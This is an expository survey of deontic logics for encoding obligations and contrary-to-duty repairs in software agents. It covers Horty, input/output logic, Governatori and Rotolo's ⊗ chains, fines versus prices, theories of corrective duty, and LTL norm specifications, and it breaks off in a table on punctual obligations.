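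In Horty's gambling example, an agent with five dollars can keep them or make a bet that leaves it with ten dollars or nothing. The best history is the one where it bets and wins, so a ranking of histories implies that it ought to be the case that the agent bets, but it doesn't follow that the agent ought to bet. Horty therefore ranks choices instead. One choice is better than another if all its outcomes are at least as good as all the other's, and the reverse doesn't hold. Neither betting nor keeping the money is better in this sense, so the agent has no duty to do either.

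This suits agents that cannot control the results of their actions. The agent that disclosed a record can send a notice but cannot ensure it arrives. Sending one is still the better choice as long as a lost notice is no worse than no notice.

van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, examines what happens when such a logic includes explicit statements about time. Horty gives each complete history a numerical value. Earlier work by Yuko Murakami had shown that, without temporal operators, the logic can't distinguish between using many values and using just 0 and 1. van Berkel proves that with temporal operators it can.

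The proof uses a story about John and Paul, who each ought to try to work things out. If they succeed, each ought to thank the other, and if they don't, each ought to get help from friends. With only two values, the first duty requires either that every history in which both comply has value 1 or that every history in which both violate it has value 0. In the first case, nothing they do after complying can change the value, so they can't have a duty to thank each other that they could violate. In the second case, the same is true of the duty to get help. Having more values avoids this problem. In van Berkel's model, histories in which they work things out have values of 3 or 4, and the others 1 or 2.

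Two values, such as pass and fail for an agent's whole run, are also too few for the disclosure agent. Suppose each course of action has only one outcome. After a disclosure, telling the customer must be better than not telling, so it must have value 1. But then disclosing a record and telling the customer is as good as never disclosing it. Assigning values to moments instead of whole histories, and starting afresh at each moment, makes John and Paul's duties consistent again, but those values would not rank the repaired history below the clean one.

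### Where the ranking comes from

Nobody can rank every situation by hand for a realistic agent, since twenty yes-or-no features already make more than a million situations. It is more natural to derive the ranking from the norms. In Parent's system, one situation is at least as good as another if every norm violated in the first is also violated in the second. The four disclosure outcomes violate, respectively, no norms, only the ban, the ban and the duty to tell, and all three norms, so this rule orders them correctly. In Chisholm's story, going without telling violates a different norm from staying at home quietly, so the two are incomparable. This seems more honest than ranking them without a basis.

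This method also keeps unrelated duties in force. Parent proves that an obligation's condition can be strengthened whenever no more specific norm overrides the obligation and the agent can still fulfil it under the stronger condition. The duty to keep the napkin on the lap therefore still holds, as does the duty to pay taxes after missing the party.

When a norm has an exception, the classical ranking can imply that the exception ought never to arise. For example, "don't eat with your fingers" and "eat asparagus with your fingers" together imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. You don't eat with your fingers in any of the best situations, but you do in the best situations with asparagus, so none of the best situations overall includes asparagus. Likewise, if the disclosure agent must hand over a record when a court orders it, the ranking would imply that courts ought not to issue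 orders.

Parent avoids this by not counting a norm as violated when another norm overrides it. An overriding norm must conflict with the general one and have a more specific condition, and that condition must be compatible with obeying the general norm. A court order meets the last requirement because a court can issue it before the agent has disclosed anything. "If you disclose a record, disclose it encrypted" does not, because its condition already violates the ban on disclosure, so the ban still counts as violated. A second ranking orders situations by how normal they are, which keeps the general ban true while exceptions exist. Obligations then depend on the most normal situations that satisfy their conditions, and for the general ban these contain no court orders. The designer has to supply the facts about what is normal.

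Whether a ranking still shows that the agent violated a duty depends on which situations it covers, as in Won's case of the firefighter who missed the train. If it keeps the situations without a disclosure, the duty not to disclose, O(not d), stays true alongside the disclosure, d, and together they show the violation. If the program drops those situations to find out what to do next, the ranking no longer shows the violation. Prakken and Sergot describe a remedy in Job van Eck's temporal logic, where each obligation has a time. At 5 pm it is still true that "at 2 pm it was obligatory not to disclose at 3 pm", and that the agent disclosed the record at 3 pm.

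Even then, an outcome's place in the ranking doesn't identify the broken norm. Two runs could be equally bad when one agent disclosed a record and another deleted one, but the agents would owe different repairs to different people. The ordering built from Parent's sets of violated norms loses this information, so an agent that has to make amends needs to keep the sets.

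## Rules that list a duty and its repairs in order

An agent that must make amends needs to know which norm it violated. One way to ensure this is to represent the norms explicitly and calculate which obligations they produce in each situation. Most of the logics described so far instead start from the obligations and define when a sentence such as O(tell) is true. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that traditional deontic logic represents only the obligations and permissions that hold in a given context, not the norms behind them.

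There is also a philosophical reason to start from norms. People can obey, break or criticise the norm "go and help your neighbours", but it is neither true nor false, unlike the statement "Jones stayed at home". Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, point out that philosophers had noticed this more than half a century earlier, but that logicians kept joining norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements.

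### Norms as pairs

In their alternative, input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires when a holds. The pair has no truth value. Given a set of norms and some facts, the simplest version of the logic finds the obligations in three steps:

1. Take everything that follows from the facts in classical logic.
2. Collect x from every pair whose condition a is among the results.
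3. Take everything that follows from the collected requirements.

The facts do not become obligations, so "Given that you kill, you ought to kill" doesn't follow here, although it is always true in a ranking. Makinson and van der Torre call the result simple-minded output and describe two optional additions. One allows reasoning by cases, so that if the norms require x given a and require x given b, they also require x given "a or b". The other reuses obligations as further conditions, which amounts to deontic detachment. A designer can use either, both or neither, which makes four versions.

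Chisholm's norms become three pairs:

- (always, go)
- (go, tell)
- (not go, not tell)

Suppose the only fact is that Jones doesn't go. The first and third pairs apply, so simple-minded output contains "go", "not tell", and their conjunction, which is the pragmatic oddity again. If obligations can serve as conditions, "go" also triggers the second pair. The output then contains both "tell" and "not tell", and by step 3 everything becomes obligatory.

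Makinson and van der Torre's *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) proposes using only norms whose output is consistent with the facts. A program looks for the largest such subsets, meaning those to which it cannot add another norm without making the output contradict the facts. Any subset containing (always, go) yields "go", which contradicts the fact that Jones doesn't go. The largest consistent subset therefore consists of the other two pairs, and all four versions of the logic correctly yield "not tell" from it. Before any facts about Jones are settled, all three norms are usable, and the versions that reuse obligations yield "go" and "tell".

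The constrained output alone has the drowning problem, because it omits Jones's duty to go. But the program leaves the pair (always, go) out of only that one calculation and keeps it in the list. It can still record the violation by checking separately, for each pair, whether the facts satisfy the condition and contradict the requirement.

Makinson and van der Torre themselves have doubts about the constraint. Suppose one norm forbids a cottage to have a fence or a dog, and another requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. If the cottage has a dog, the constraint removes the first norm, and the output is correctly a fence and a sign. But if the drafter splits the first norm into "no fence" and "no dog", there are two largest subsets. One yields "no fence" and the other yields a fence and a sign, so the program needs a policy for choosing between them or combining them. In another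 variant, the combined ban is the only norm. If there is a dog, the constraint removes the whole norm, including the ban on fences, which the owner could still obey. Splitting every norm into its smallest parts beforehand would solve this case, but Makinson and van der Torre say it "looks suspiciously like hacking".

They also ask whether the output must be consistent with the facts, and tentatively answer that it must if the facts are unalterable but need not if the facts can still change. A program would therefore need to distinguish facts that can't be changed, such as a disclosure, from facts that can, such as where a dog lives.

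Other researchers have changed the rules of inference instead. In the basic versions, a norm that applies given a also applies given anything that implies a, which is why the ban on fences applies to cottages with dogs. Makinson and van der Torre consider dropping this principle altogether too heavy-handed. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic*, which takes the gentle murder as its motivating example, replaces the principle with a weaker one. On the practical side, *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates input/output reasoning into the problem of whether a propositional formula can be true, for which good solvers already exist.

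However, a pair does not show whether its requirement makes up for a violation. The pair (d, n), which is the duty to tell the customer after a disclosure, has the same form as a duty to stop at a red light.

### Building a chain

Governatori and Rotolo put a duty and its repair into a single rule. They write A ⊗ B for "A is obligatory, and if someone violates A, B is obligatory as its repair". Doing either is acceptable, as with "A or B", but the order matters because A is better. A rule has its conditions to the left of an arrow and its duties to the right, and a rule with no conditions always applies.

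The paper combines the two because laws usually state an obligation along with what follows if someone violates it, and because a norm's meaning depends on the other norms around it. It also assumes that a norm must be possible to violate, because a norm that nobody can violate gives no one a reason to act.

Their introduction rule builds chains out of separate norms. In its simple form, it is:

- From ⇒ A and not A ⇒ C, derive ⇒ A ⊗ C.

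If the two norms have further conditions, the chain inherits them all. The rule also extends existing chains:

- From ⇒ A ⊗ B and not A, not B ⇒ C, derive ⇒ A ⊗ B ⊗ C.

The norms for the agent that can read customers' records provide an example. As before, d means disclosing a record and n means telling the customer before midnight. The system has no "and", so q means stopping work and reporting, treated as one act.

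| Line | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⇒ not d | The ban on disclosure |
| 2 | d ⇒ n | The duty to tell the customer |
| 3 | d, not n ⇒ q | The duty to stop and report |
| 4 | ⇒ not d ⊗ n | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | ⇒ not d ⊗ n ⊗ q | Lines 4 and 3 |

Line 5 makes the other four redundant. Lines 1 and 4 are shorter versions of it, and lines 2 and 3 describe what it requires after one or two violations. Governatori and Rotolo say that the chain in line 5 subsumes these rules, and they discard them. The chain also subsumes a rule that skips one of its steps. For example, lines 1 and 3 together give "not n ⇒ not d ⊗ q", which applies when the agent hasn't told the customer. This rule would have remained under the definition of subsumption in *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*, their preliminary version from 2002.

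A program has to derive all the chains before it discards any rules, because a rule that one chain makes redundant may still be needed to build another chain.

The elimination rule deals with repairs that cancel out:

- From ⇒ A ⊗ B and not A ⇒ not B, derive ⇒ A.

Suppose one norm requires the agent to tell the customer after a disclosure, and another forbids this because the police may be investigating. Governatori and Rotolo don't regard this as a contradiction, since an agent that discloses nothing satisfies both norms. In their view, the two norms are just a strange way of repeating the ban on disclosure. This is a reasonable judgment about the norms, but it doesn't help an agent that has already disclosed a record.

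In this logic, two opposite duties conflict only if neither has a repair. An agent with a duty to send a report and a duty not to send it therefore has conflicting duties. Adding a fee for not sending the report removes the conflict, because the agent can then withhold it and pay. A drafter using the logic to look for mistakes would probably still want to know that the two duties are opposed.

### Ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal situations

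Governatori and Rotolo classify situations by how far down the chain they have to go to find a duty the agent has fulfilled. For a rule whose conditions hold, a situation is:

- **ideal** if the agent fulfils the first duty in the chain;
- **sub-ideal** if it violates the first duty but fulfils a later one;
- **non-ideal** if it violates all of them.

If a rule's conditions don't hold, the situation is ideal under that rule. When there are several rules, the situation as a whole is non-ideal if it is non-ideal under any of them. Otherwise, it is sub-ideal if it is sub-ideal under any of them.

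| What the agent does | Status under ⇒ not d ⊗ n ⊗ q |
|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | Ideal |
| Discloses a record and tells the customer in time | Sub-ideal |
| Discloses a record, misses midnight, stops and reports | Sub-ideal |
| Discloses a record, misses midnight, works on | Non-ideal |

This distinguishes repaired violations from unrepaired ones and ranks both as worse than no violation. It doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, although telling the customer in time is clearly better. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation but leave them to future work. The position of the first fulfilled duty would be an obvious measure of degree within a single chain, but it gives no way to compare violations of different chains.

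The classification also depends on building the chains first. If the three norms stay separate, an agent that discloses a record and tells the customer is in a non-ideal situation, because it has violated the first norm, which has no repair of its own. Governatori and Rotolo therefore evaluate a situation only against the finished set of chains.

To find out what an agent ought to do, they look for the smallest consistent additions to the facts that make the situation at least sub-ideal. In Chisholm's example, the introduction rule applies once, to "⇒ go" and "not go ⇒ not tell", and the result is two rules:

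- go ⇒ tell
- ⇒ go ⊗ not tell

If Jones stays at home but tells his neighbours that he is coming, he violates both duties in the chain, and the situation is non-ideal. If he stays at home and keeps quiet, the situation is sub-ideal. So if he doesn't go, he ought to keep quiet, and the chain still lists his violated duty to go first. But before anything is settled, the method gives two answers: he goes and tells them, or he stays at home and keeps quiet. A program needs a further step that prefers ideal situations to sub-ideal ones.

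The gentle murder works in much the same way. The norms combine into "⇒ not kill ⊗ kill gently", so if Smith kills, he ought to do it gently. No contradiction arises, partly because the system cannot express that killing gently is a way of killing, which is the fact that caused the trouble in standard deontic logic. Governatori and Rotolo reply that one can replace "kill gently" with "kill" in the second norm, so that the chain becomes "not kill ⊗ kill". They take this to show that their system stays consistent, but it does so only because the ban on killing has become a rule that every possible situation satisfies.

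### Adding exceptions

The ⊗ system cannot express that one norm overrides another, as the rule for cottages by the sea overrides the ban on fences. Researchers therefore combined it with defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a version made up of facts, rules, and a superiority relation that specifies which rules are stronger than which. Some rules produce obligations and others produce permissions, and only obligation rules can contain ⊗.

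A program can derive an obligation only if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite loses to a stronger rule. A rule supports its first duty as soon as its conditions hold. It supports a later duty only if the program has derived each earlier duty in the chain and found that the agent violated it.

Suppose the disclosure agent may hand over a record when a court orders it:

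- r1: ⇒ not d ⊗ n ⊗ q (an obligation rule)
- r2: court order ⇒ d (a permission rule)
- r2 is stronger than r1.

Shortly after midnight, the facts are that the agent disclosed a record and didn't tell the customer. The derivation goes as follows:

1. r1 has no conditions, so it supports the duty not to disclose. r2 would oppose this duty, but there is no court order. The agent therefore ought not to disclose.
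2. The agent disclosed a record, which violates that duty, so r1 now supports the duty to tell the customer. No rule opposes it.
3. The agent didn't tell the customer, so r1 supports the duty to stop and report. Again, no rule opposes it.

The program derives three obligations, of which the agent has violated two and can still fulfil the third. If there had been a court order, r2 would have defeated r1 in the first step. The agent would then have been permitted to disclose and would have violated no duty, so the derivation would have stopped there and the agent would not have owed the customer a notice. The logic therefore distinguishes exceptions from violations.

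This depends on the designer getting the details right. If the designer forgets to specify that r2 is stronger, then whenever there is a court order, the program derives neither the ban nor the explicit permission. The disclosure then violates nothing, even though nobody decided to allow it. The facts also need care, because the paper's definition lets a program move past a duty whenever the facts don't list it as fulfilled. At five past three, the agent hasn't told the customer yet, so the program would already derive the duty to stop and report. Later versions of ⊗ add time, so they can distinguish a duty that is still open from one that the agent has violated.

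In return, the logic's conclusions are quick to compute. Governatori and colleagues prove that their algorithm computes every conclusion of a set of rules in time proportional to the set's size, or O(S), where S is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of basic statements or their negations. S excludes entries in the superiority relation, which the paper assumes a program can look up in constant time. The time bound also excludes the work of building the chains from separate norms.

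The paper applies the logic to section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence. The ban and its civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units form a chain, and a stronger rule permits licence holders to engage in these activities. This encoding is compact, but it treats a sanction as something the violator does to make amends. Its basic elements also cannot contain "or", and it omits the criminal penalty of a fine, two years in prison or both.

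### Duties that repair nothing

The introduction rule treats every duty that applies given not-A as a repair for violating A. This is plausible for telling the customer, but much less so for Jones, whose silence doesn't help his neighbours, or for Smith, whose gentleness doesn't compensate Jones. Logging is also a doubtful repair. Suppose the company has only two norms, a ban on disclosure and a requirement to log any disclosure. The rule derives "⇒ not d ⊗ log", so an agent that discloses a record and logs it counts as having made amends. If the company also requires the agent to tell the customer, the rule derives two chains, and the agent has to both log the disclosure and tell the customer to avoid a non-ideal verdict. The mistake therefore matters most when the real repair is missing from the norms.

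*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori 2014) later distinguished compensatory obligations from ordinary conditional ones. A compensatory obligation applies only when A was obligatory and someone violated it, whereas "given not-A, B is obligatory" can apply without any violation. Governatori uses an invented privacy act to argue that this difference matters. A norm in the conditional form would require an organisation to destroy personal data it had collected, even if it had permission to collect them.

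In *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (2016), Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues go further and treat compensatory obligations as a subclass of contrary-to-duty obligations. They use ⊗ only for compensation and a separate operator O for the resulting obligations. A drafter can then write "⇒ not d ⊗ n" for the duty to tell the customer and "if d, then O(log)" for the duty to log the disclosure. Likewise, Jones can have a duty to keep quiet that doesn't count as compensation.

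This answers the objection, but someone now has to decide which duties are repairs and write them as chains, whereas the 2006 system could identify repairs from the form of the norms. I think a person should make this decision, because nothing in the form of "if you disclose a record, do x" shows whether x makes up for the disclosure.

The same paper covers cases where another norm overrides the first duty in a chain. Suppose a court requires the agent to disclose a record, overriding the company's rule "not d ⊗ n", and the agent obeys the court. The agent must then tell the customer if the second duty applies whenever the first goes unfulfilled, but not if it applies only when the first is violated, because the overridden ban was not in force. The 2016 paper provides axioms for both readings. It seems right to leave the choice open, since some legislators might well want the customer told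 either way.

The pragmatic oddity needs a separate remedy. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (2022) argues that a violated duty and its repair can be in force together but should not be joined with "and". It supports joining two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other. The duties to tell the customer and to pay taxes can still form a single obligation under this restriction.

### Alternative repairs

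Sometimes any one of several acts would make amends. Governatori and Rotolo imagine that John eats a piece of cake that his mother was saving for guests, and that she tells him to buy another cake or apologise. The 2006 system cannot express "buy or apologise" directly, so they use two chains:

- ⇒ leave the cake ⊗ buy another ⊗ apologise
- ⇒ leave the cake ⊗ apologise ⊗ buy another

Whichever repair John makes, the outcome is sub-ideal under both chains. The first chain alone would allow either repair, but it would make the apology a response to John's failure to buy a cake. The second chain removes this preference for the cake. Repairs that must all happen are simpler to encode. "Stop and report" becomes two chains, one ending in "stop" and the other in "report", so if an agent only stops working, the outcome is non-ideal under the second.

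The 2016 version allows "and" and "or" inside the elements of a chain, so John's mother needs only the chain "leave the cake ⊗ (buy another or apologise)". This makes the norms easier to write, but the linear-time theorem doesn't cover such formulas. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proves that a large part of a closely related logic is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is always true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem.

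### What a chain adds

Lang's main result concerns which obligations a chain produces. He translates the chain not d ⊗ n ⊗ q into three ordinary statements:

- O(not d)
- If d, then O(n)
- If d and not n, then O(q)

He proves that the same obligations always follow from a chain and from its translation. An agent that only needs to know what to do next could therefore use the ordinary conditional obligations. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of axioms, which is useful because, as Lang observes, there are many rival systems and no consensus on which is best.

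The translation also shows that the chain does little to resolve Chisholm's paradox. Jones's norms become O(go), "if he goes, O(tell)" and "if he doesn't go, O(not tell)". With this translation, standard deontic logic already gave the right instruction about telling, but it made the second sentence redundant. Lang's underlying logic avoids the further conclusion that Jones ought to go without telling because it doesn't allow obligations to be joined with "and", a restriction unrelated to ⊗.

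In the system Lang studies, the chain can't be derived from the three statements, because they don't include the information that one duty compensates for the violation of another. That information matters when judging what an agent has done. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10% interest. She fails to meet the first two obligations but pays the full amount with 10% interest. She has violated two rules if the contract consists of three separate rules, but if it is a single chain, she has complied with it, though less than ideally. Governatori and colleagues prefer the chain because they think she has legally complied with the contract.

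## Whether repair cancels the wrong

In the view of Governatori and colleagues, the customer who paid her invoice late, with 10% interest, complied with the contract. Her supplier might say that she broke it, and that the interest settled what she owed for doing so. A third possibility is that the contract offered credit at a stated rate, and she took it. She paid the same amount in each case, but a program that records her conduct has to use one of these descriptions.

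Each description corresponds to a general reading of norms with repairs:

- On the compliance reading, repair makes the conduct lawful, though less than ideal.
- On the debt reading, the breach remains a wrong and creates a new debt. Repair pays off the debt and nothing else.
- On the price reading, the norm only ever offered a choice between complying and paying, so someone who pays has done nothing wrong.

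The ⊗ operator, which ranks a repaired outcome as acceptable but second-best, fits the compliance reading. In their preliminary version, Governatori and Rotolo argue that a norm with a repair gives people alternative reasons to act, since they can either do x or face the sanction. They cite Hans Kelsen and Alan Ross Anderson, who went further.

### Norms as directions to punish

Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, held that a legal norm is essentially a direction to officials to impose a sanction. On this view, the law against theft directs courts to punish thieves, and "do not steal" is shorthand for that. The ban on disclosing customers' records becomes "if the agent discloses a record, the operator ought to cut off its access", which is addressed to the operator. The agent can work out what to avoid only if it has a reason to keep its access.

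In the 1950s, the American logician Anderson used a similar idea to define "a is obligatory" as meaning that, necessarily, if a is false, there is a sanction. He also assumed that the sanction is avoidable. It follows that nobody has contradictory duties. If a and not-a were both obligatory, each would bring the sanction, and since one of them must be true, the sanction would be unavoidable.

The sanction has to mean something like being liable to punishment, rather than actually being punished, because some thieves are never caught. The definition still handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly. If Jones's staying at home necessarily brings the sanction, then so does staying at home and saying he is coming, or staying at home and burning down the neighbours' house. The norm against a false announcement therefore adds nothing, and once Jones has stayed at home he has no further reason to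 avoid making one. Giving each norm its own sanction solves this, and some methods for training agents do something similar with numerical penalties.

### Fines and prices

The main objection to the price reading is that it erases the difference between a fine and a price. A standard source for this distinction in law and economics is *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984), which defines a price as what people pay for doing what is permitted and a sanction as what they suffer for doing what is forbidden. A driver who pays $20 for a parking space and a driver who gets a $20 ticket for blocking a fire exit lose the same amount, but only the second has done something wrong.

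In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, Migotti rejects the argument that the difference between fines and prices has no practical importance because both work by attaching costs to actions. He grants, though, that it is easy to make some penalties look just like prices.

The best-known field evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and the contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, for delays of ten minutes or more. They dropped it at the start of week 17. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published data:

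| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and say that their data can't refute either. One is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness, from taking advantage of a patient teacher to buying a service. The other is that parents had not known how the centre might respond to frequent lateness, and the small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Only the first explanation supports the idea that people treat fines as prices. Under the second, parents could have still thought that lateness was wrong after learning that the penalty was small.

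The fine was also a poor example of repair. The money went to the owner, while the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), found the same pattern with the same fine, and the increase in lateness was larger among families who had already been late more often. But when researchers described the day-care situation in online surveys, a fine made respondents less inclined to be late, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that a large enough fine would presumably deter almost anyone.

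*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) compared the two kinds of charge in an online experiment where participants could take money from another person. Some had to pay a fee before taking any, while others had to pay a fine of the same size afterwards. The fee reduced the total amount taken, whereas it should have increased it if a price gives people permission. The fine had no significant effect on the total. Both charges made people take money less often, but made those who still took it take more. According to Teixeira, the apparent logic is that taking money is wrong, but anyone who does it anyway may as well take a lot.

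So charges sometimes weaken people's restraint, but at least in this experiment, calling the charge a price didn't cause this. These findings don't show that a fine is a price. Even if every parent in Haifa had treated the fine as a price, the centres could still have meant it as a penalty, and an encoding has to represent what the norm means.

### What the wrongdoer owes afterwards

The debt reading needs an explanation of why a broken duty creates a debt. One kind of answer is that compensation continues something that existed before the wrong. In *Compensation and Continuity*, Steel (2020) distinguishes three versions, in which what continues is the duty, the victim's right or the reasons behind the duty. Steel argues that all three are defensible when properly stated.

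The view that the original duty continues after a breach fits late payments well, since a customer who misses a payment on Monday still owes it on Friday. It fits irreversible harm less well. Fornaroli, in *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, imagines someone who carelessly breaks a friend's porcelain dog. Nobody can now fulfil the duty to be careful with that dog, even in part. A defender could reply that the original duty was broader and required the careless person to leave the friend no worse off. This preserves the continuity, but it comes close to the price reading, because someone could then fulfil the duty by smashing the dog and paying for it.

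Continuity of the right avoids that result. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that the friend's right to the dog survives the breakage, so the wrongdoer has to give back control of the dog or of a substitute. Fornaroli objects that how much the wrongdoer owes then depends on luck, because the same careless gesture, with the same disregard for the friend's right, might break a cheap ornament or a precious one. Ripstein replies that the obligation has no magnitude but a violation of it always does, and that only a transfer of the same magnitude can address the violation. Fornaroli thinks this merely restates the problem. But Ripstein's reply describes how courts often calculate damages, which may be enough for a designer who wants an agent to follow the law.

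The third version comes from John Gardner. In his example, a father promised to take his children to the beach today and can't. The reasons for keeping the promise still apply, so he should do the next best thing and take them as soon as possible. In a passage that Psarras quotes, Gardner describes the remedial duty as a duty to conform to the original reasons as well as one still can.

Oberdiek (2023), in *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, reports that the most common criticism of this view is that it doesn't take the wrong itself seriously enough. Fornaroli illustrates this by varying Gardner's example. If there is no beach to go to tomorrow, the father might buy his children a present. He would naturally say he bought it because he had broken his promise, rather than because he had promised to take them to the beach. The breach therefore seems to be a separate reason.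 A defender of the view can accept this for presents and apologies and still say that the original reasons explain why a replacement for a broken dog should be as much like the dog as possible.

Gardner's version is attractive to designers in practice because it can produce repairs that nobody listed. If the ban on disclosure is meant to keep records private, the next best thing after a disclosure is probably to get the recipient to delete the record, which none of the company's norms mentions. But replacing rules with the reasons behind them is risky. In another of Fornaroli's examples, a driver at night slows down at a red light, checks carefully that no car is coming, and drives through, which breaks the rule even though it respects the reasons for it.

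The philosopher W. D. Ross included a duty of reparation in his 1930 list of basic duties. It rests on one's own previous wrongful act and is separate from the duty to keep promises. Ross called these duties "prima facie", meaning that each counts but a weightier one can override it. He also thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise, for instance to help someone in distress, should still make it up to the person who was relying on it. His view suggests that the agent must tell a customer about a disclosure that a court ordered, a choice that the later version of ⊗ leaves open.

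### The person who can claim the repair

In the porcelain case, the wrongdoer owes something only to the friend. Fornaroli contrasts this with picking mushrooms in a protected area, which is wrong but doesn't wrong the mushrooms. Philosophers disagree about whether the mushroom picker has a duty to make amends. Fornaroli would reserve the term "corrective duties" for wrongs done to a person, partly because that person can fairly resent the wrongdoer.

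The agent that disclosed a record owes the notice to the customer, who could presumably waive it, and the report to its operator. Stopping and reporting to the operator therefore can't make things right with the customer, who may never hear about it.

*Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) starts from the victim's rights instead of the wrongdoer's duties. It uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinctions among kinds of rights, including claims and powers. A claim corresponds to someone else's duty, as a landlord's claim to rent corresponds to the tenant's duty to pay it. A power is the ability to change what people owe each other.

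Suppose rent is due on the first of the month and the tenant still hasn't paid on the fifth. Under one kind of lease, the landlord automatically has a claim to a late fee, unless an exception applies. Under another kind, the landlord only has the power to formally recognise a breach. The tenant owes no fee until the landlord does so, and the landlord may choose to wait. The landlord and tenant can also agree to move that month's due date to the tenth, but only if the landlord hasn't already recognised a breach. Once they move the date, the landlord can't recognise a breach of the old one.

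An encoding could easily confuse a missed payment with a violation. The system logs the missed payment under either lease, but under the second lease it counts as a violation only if the landlord decides to treat it as one. The system also has a setting that determines whether the original duty ends when the remedy begins or continues alongside the remedy until the matter is resolved.

Some repairs shouldn't depend on the wronged party exercising a power. Customers can't recognise a breach they don't know about, so if the agent's duty to tell them depended on their recognising it, the agent would never have to tell anyone who didn't already know. That duty has to arise automatically, although any further compensation could wait until the customer asks for it.

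Dong and colleagues also let software agents decide whether to use these powers. In their example, a municipality pays a contractor late, and the contractor's agent compares recognising the breach with granting 30 more days. An option is permissible if the reasons that justify it weigh at least as much as the reasons that require the alternative. With the weights in the example, recognition scores 3 against 4, so the agent isn't permitted to recognise the breach. Lowering any one of the opposing weights by one point would make recognition permissible. The weights are illustrative, and Dong and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and leave its formal semantics to future work.

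### What to store

The three readings need different records:

| Reading | Who was wronged | The violation after repair | Whether repair was an option from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Needed only if the repair has a recipient | On record, marked as repaired | No |
| Debt | Needed, since this person can claim or waive the repair | On record as a wrong, with the debt closed | No |
| Price | Nobody, though someone may receive a payment | There was no violation | Yes |

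The distinction in the last column is the easiest to lose when encoding a norm. The formula "don't disclose, or tell the customer" is true whenever the agent does either, so it permits disclosure as long as the agent tells the customer. It would even let the agent send a batch of notices first and disclose the records later. Governatori and Rotolo's notation can distinguish a repair from an alternative way to comply, because the chain "not d ⊗ n" on its own makes notice (n) only a repair for disclosure (d). If the norms also produce the reverse chain, "n ⊗ not d", then giving notice and not disclosing each repair a failure to do the other, which Governatori and Rotolo interpret as an obligation to do one or the other.

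A chain in one direction still doesn't distinguish the compliance reading from the debt reading. The late customer's contract has the same chain whether her supplier considers the matter closed or remembers that she broke a contract, which might matter when she next asks for credit. The drafter has to find out which reading applies to each norm and store it separately from the chain.

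## Deadlines, repeated violations and temporal logic

The chain "not d ⊗ n ⊗ q" does not include deadlines, so a program could require the report to the operator at 3:05, with almost nine hours left to tell the customer. Many designers therefore write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli published in 1977 as a logic for reasoning about programs.

### Statements about traces

A trace is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, that an agent's behaviour produces. Time moves in steps, and LTL adds operators to ordinary propositional logic for describing what happens at later steps:

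| Formula | In English |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step ("eventually p") |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step ("always p") |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step until then |
| p R q | q is true up to and including the first step at which p is true, or forever if p never is ("p releases q") |

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the trace's first step. G ("always") and F ("eventually") can each be defined using the other, since "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p".

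Traces in Pnueli's logic are infinite. A later variant, LTLf, uses the same operators on finite traces, which suits agents that work on a task and then stop. The difference matters for duties without deadlines. Suppose an agent must eventually tell a customer something. On an infinite trace, it can keep putting this off, and there is no moment at which it has failed. On a finite trace, it has failed if the trace ends before it tells the customer.

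A program that monitors a running agent has only the beginning of a trace. In a survey for Villata's collection *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani therefore adopt three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the norm, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. At five past three, for example, the verdict on the duty to tell the customer before midnight is inconclusive.

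### Three types of obligation

Suppose a is the condition that triggers an obligation, b is what the obligation requires, and e is the deadline. A punctual obligation requires b at every step where a is true, as when drivers must stop at a red light. An achievement obligation requires the agent to make b true at least once between a and e. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep b true from a until e.

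*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies agents that learn social norms. It includes the achievement obligation "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". It expresses maintenance norms as prohibitions, such as "Don't empty the apple orchard", because that form seemed more natural.

A compliance specification is a formula that is true of exactly the traces that comply with a norm. Its negation, the violation specification, is true of exactly the traces that violate it:

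| Type | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(a → b) | F(a and not b) |
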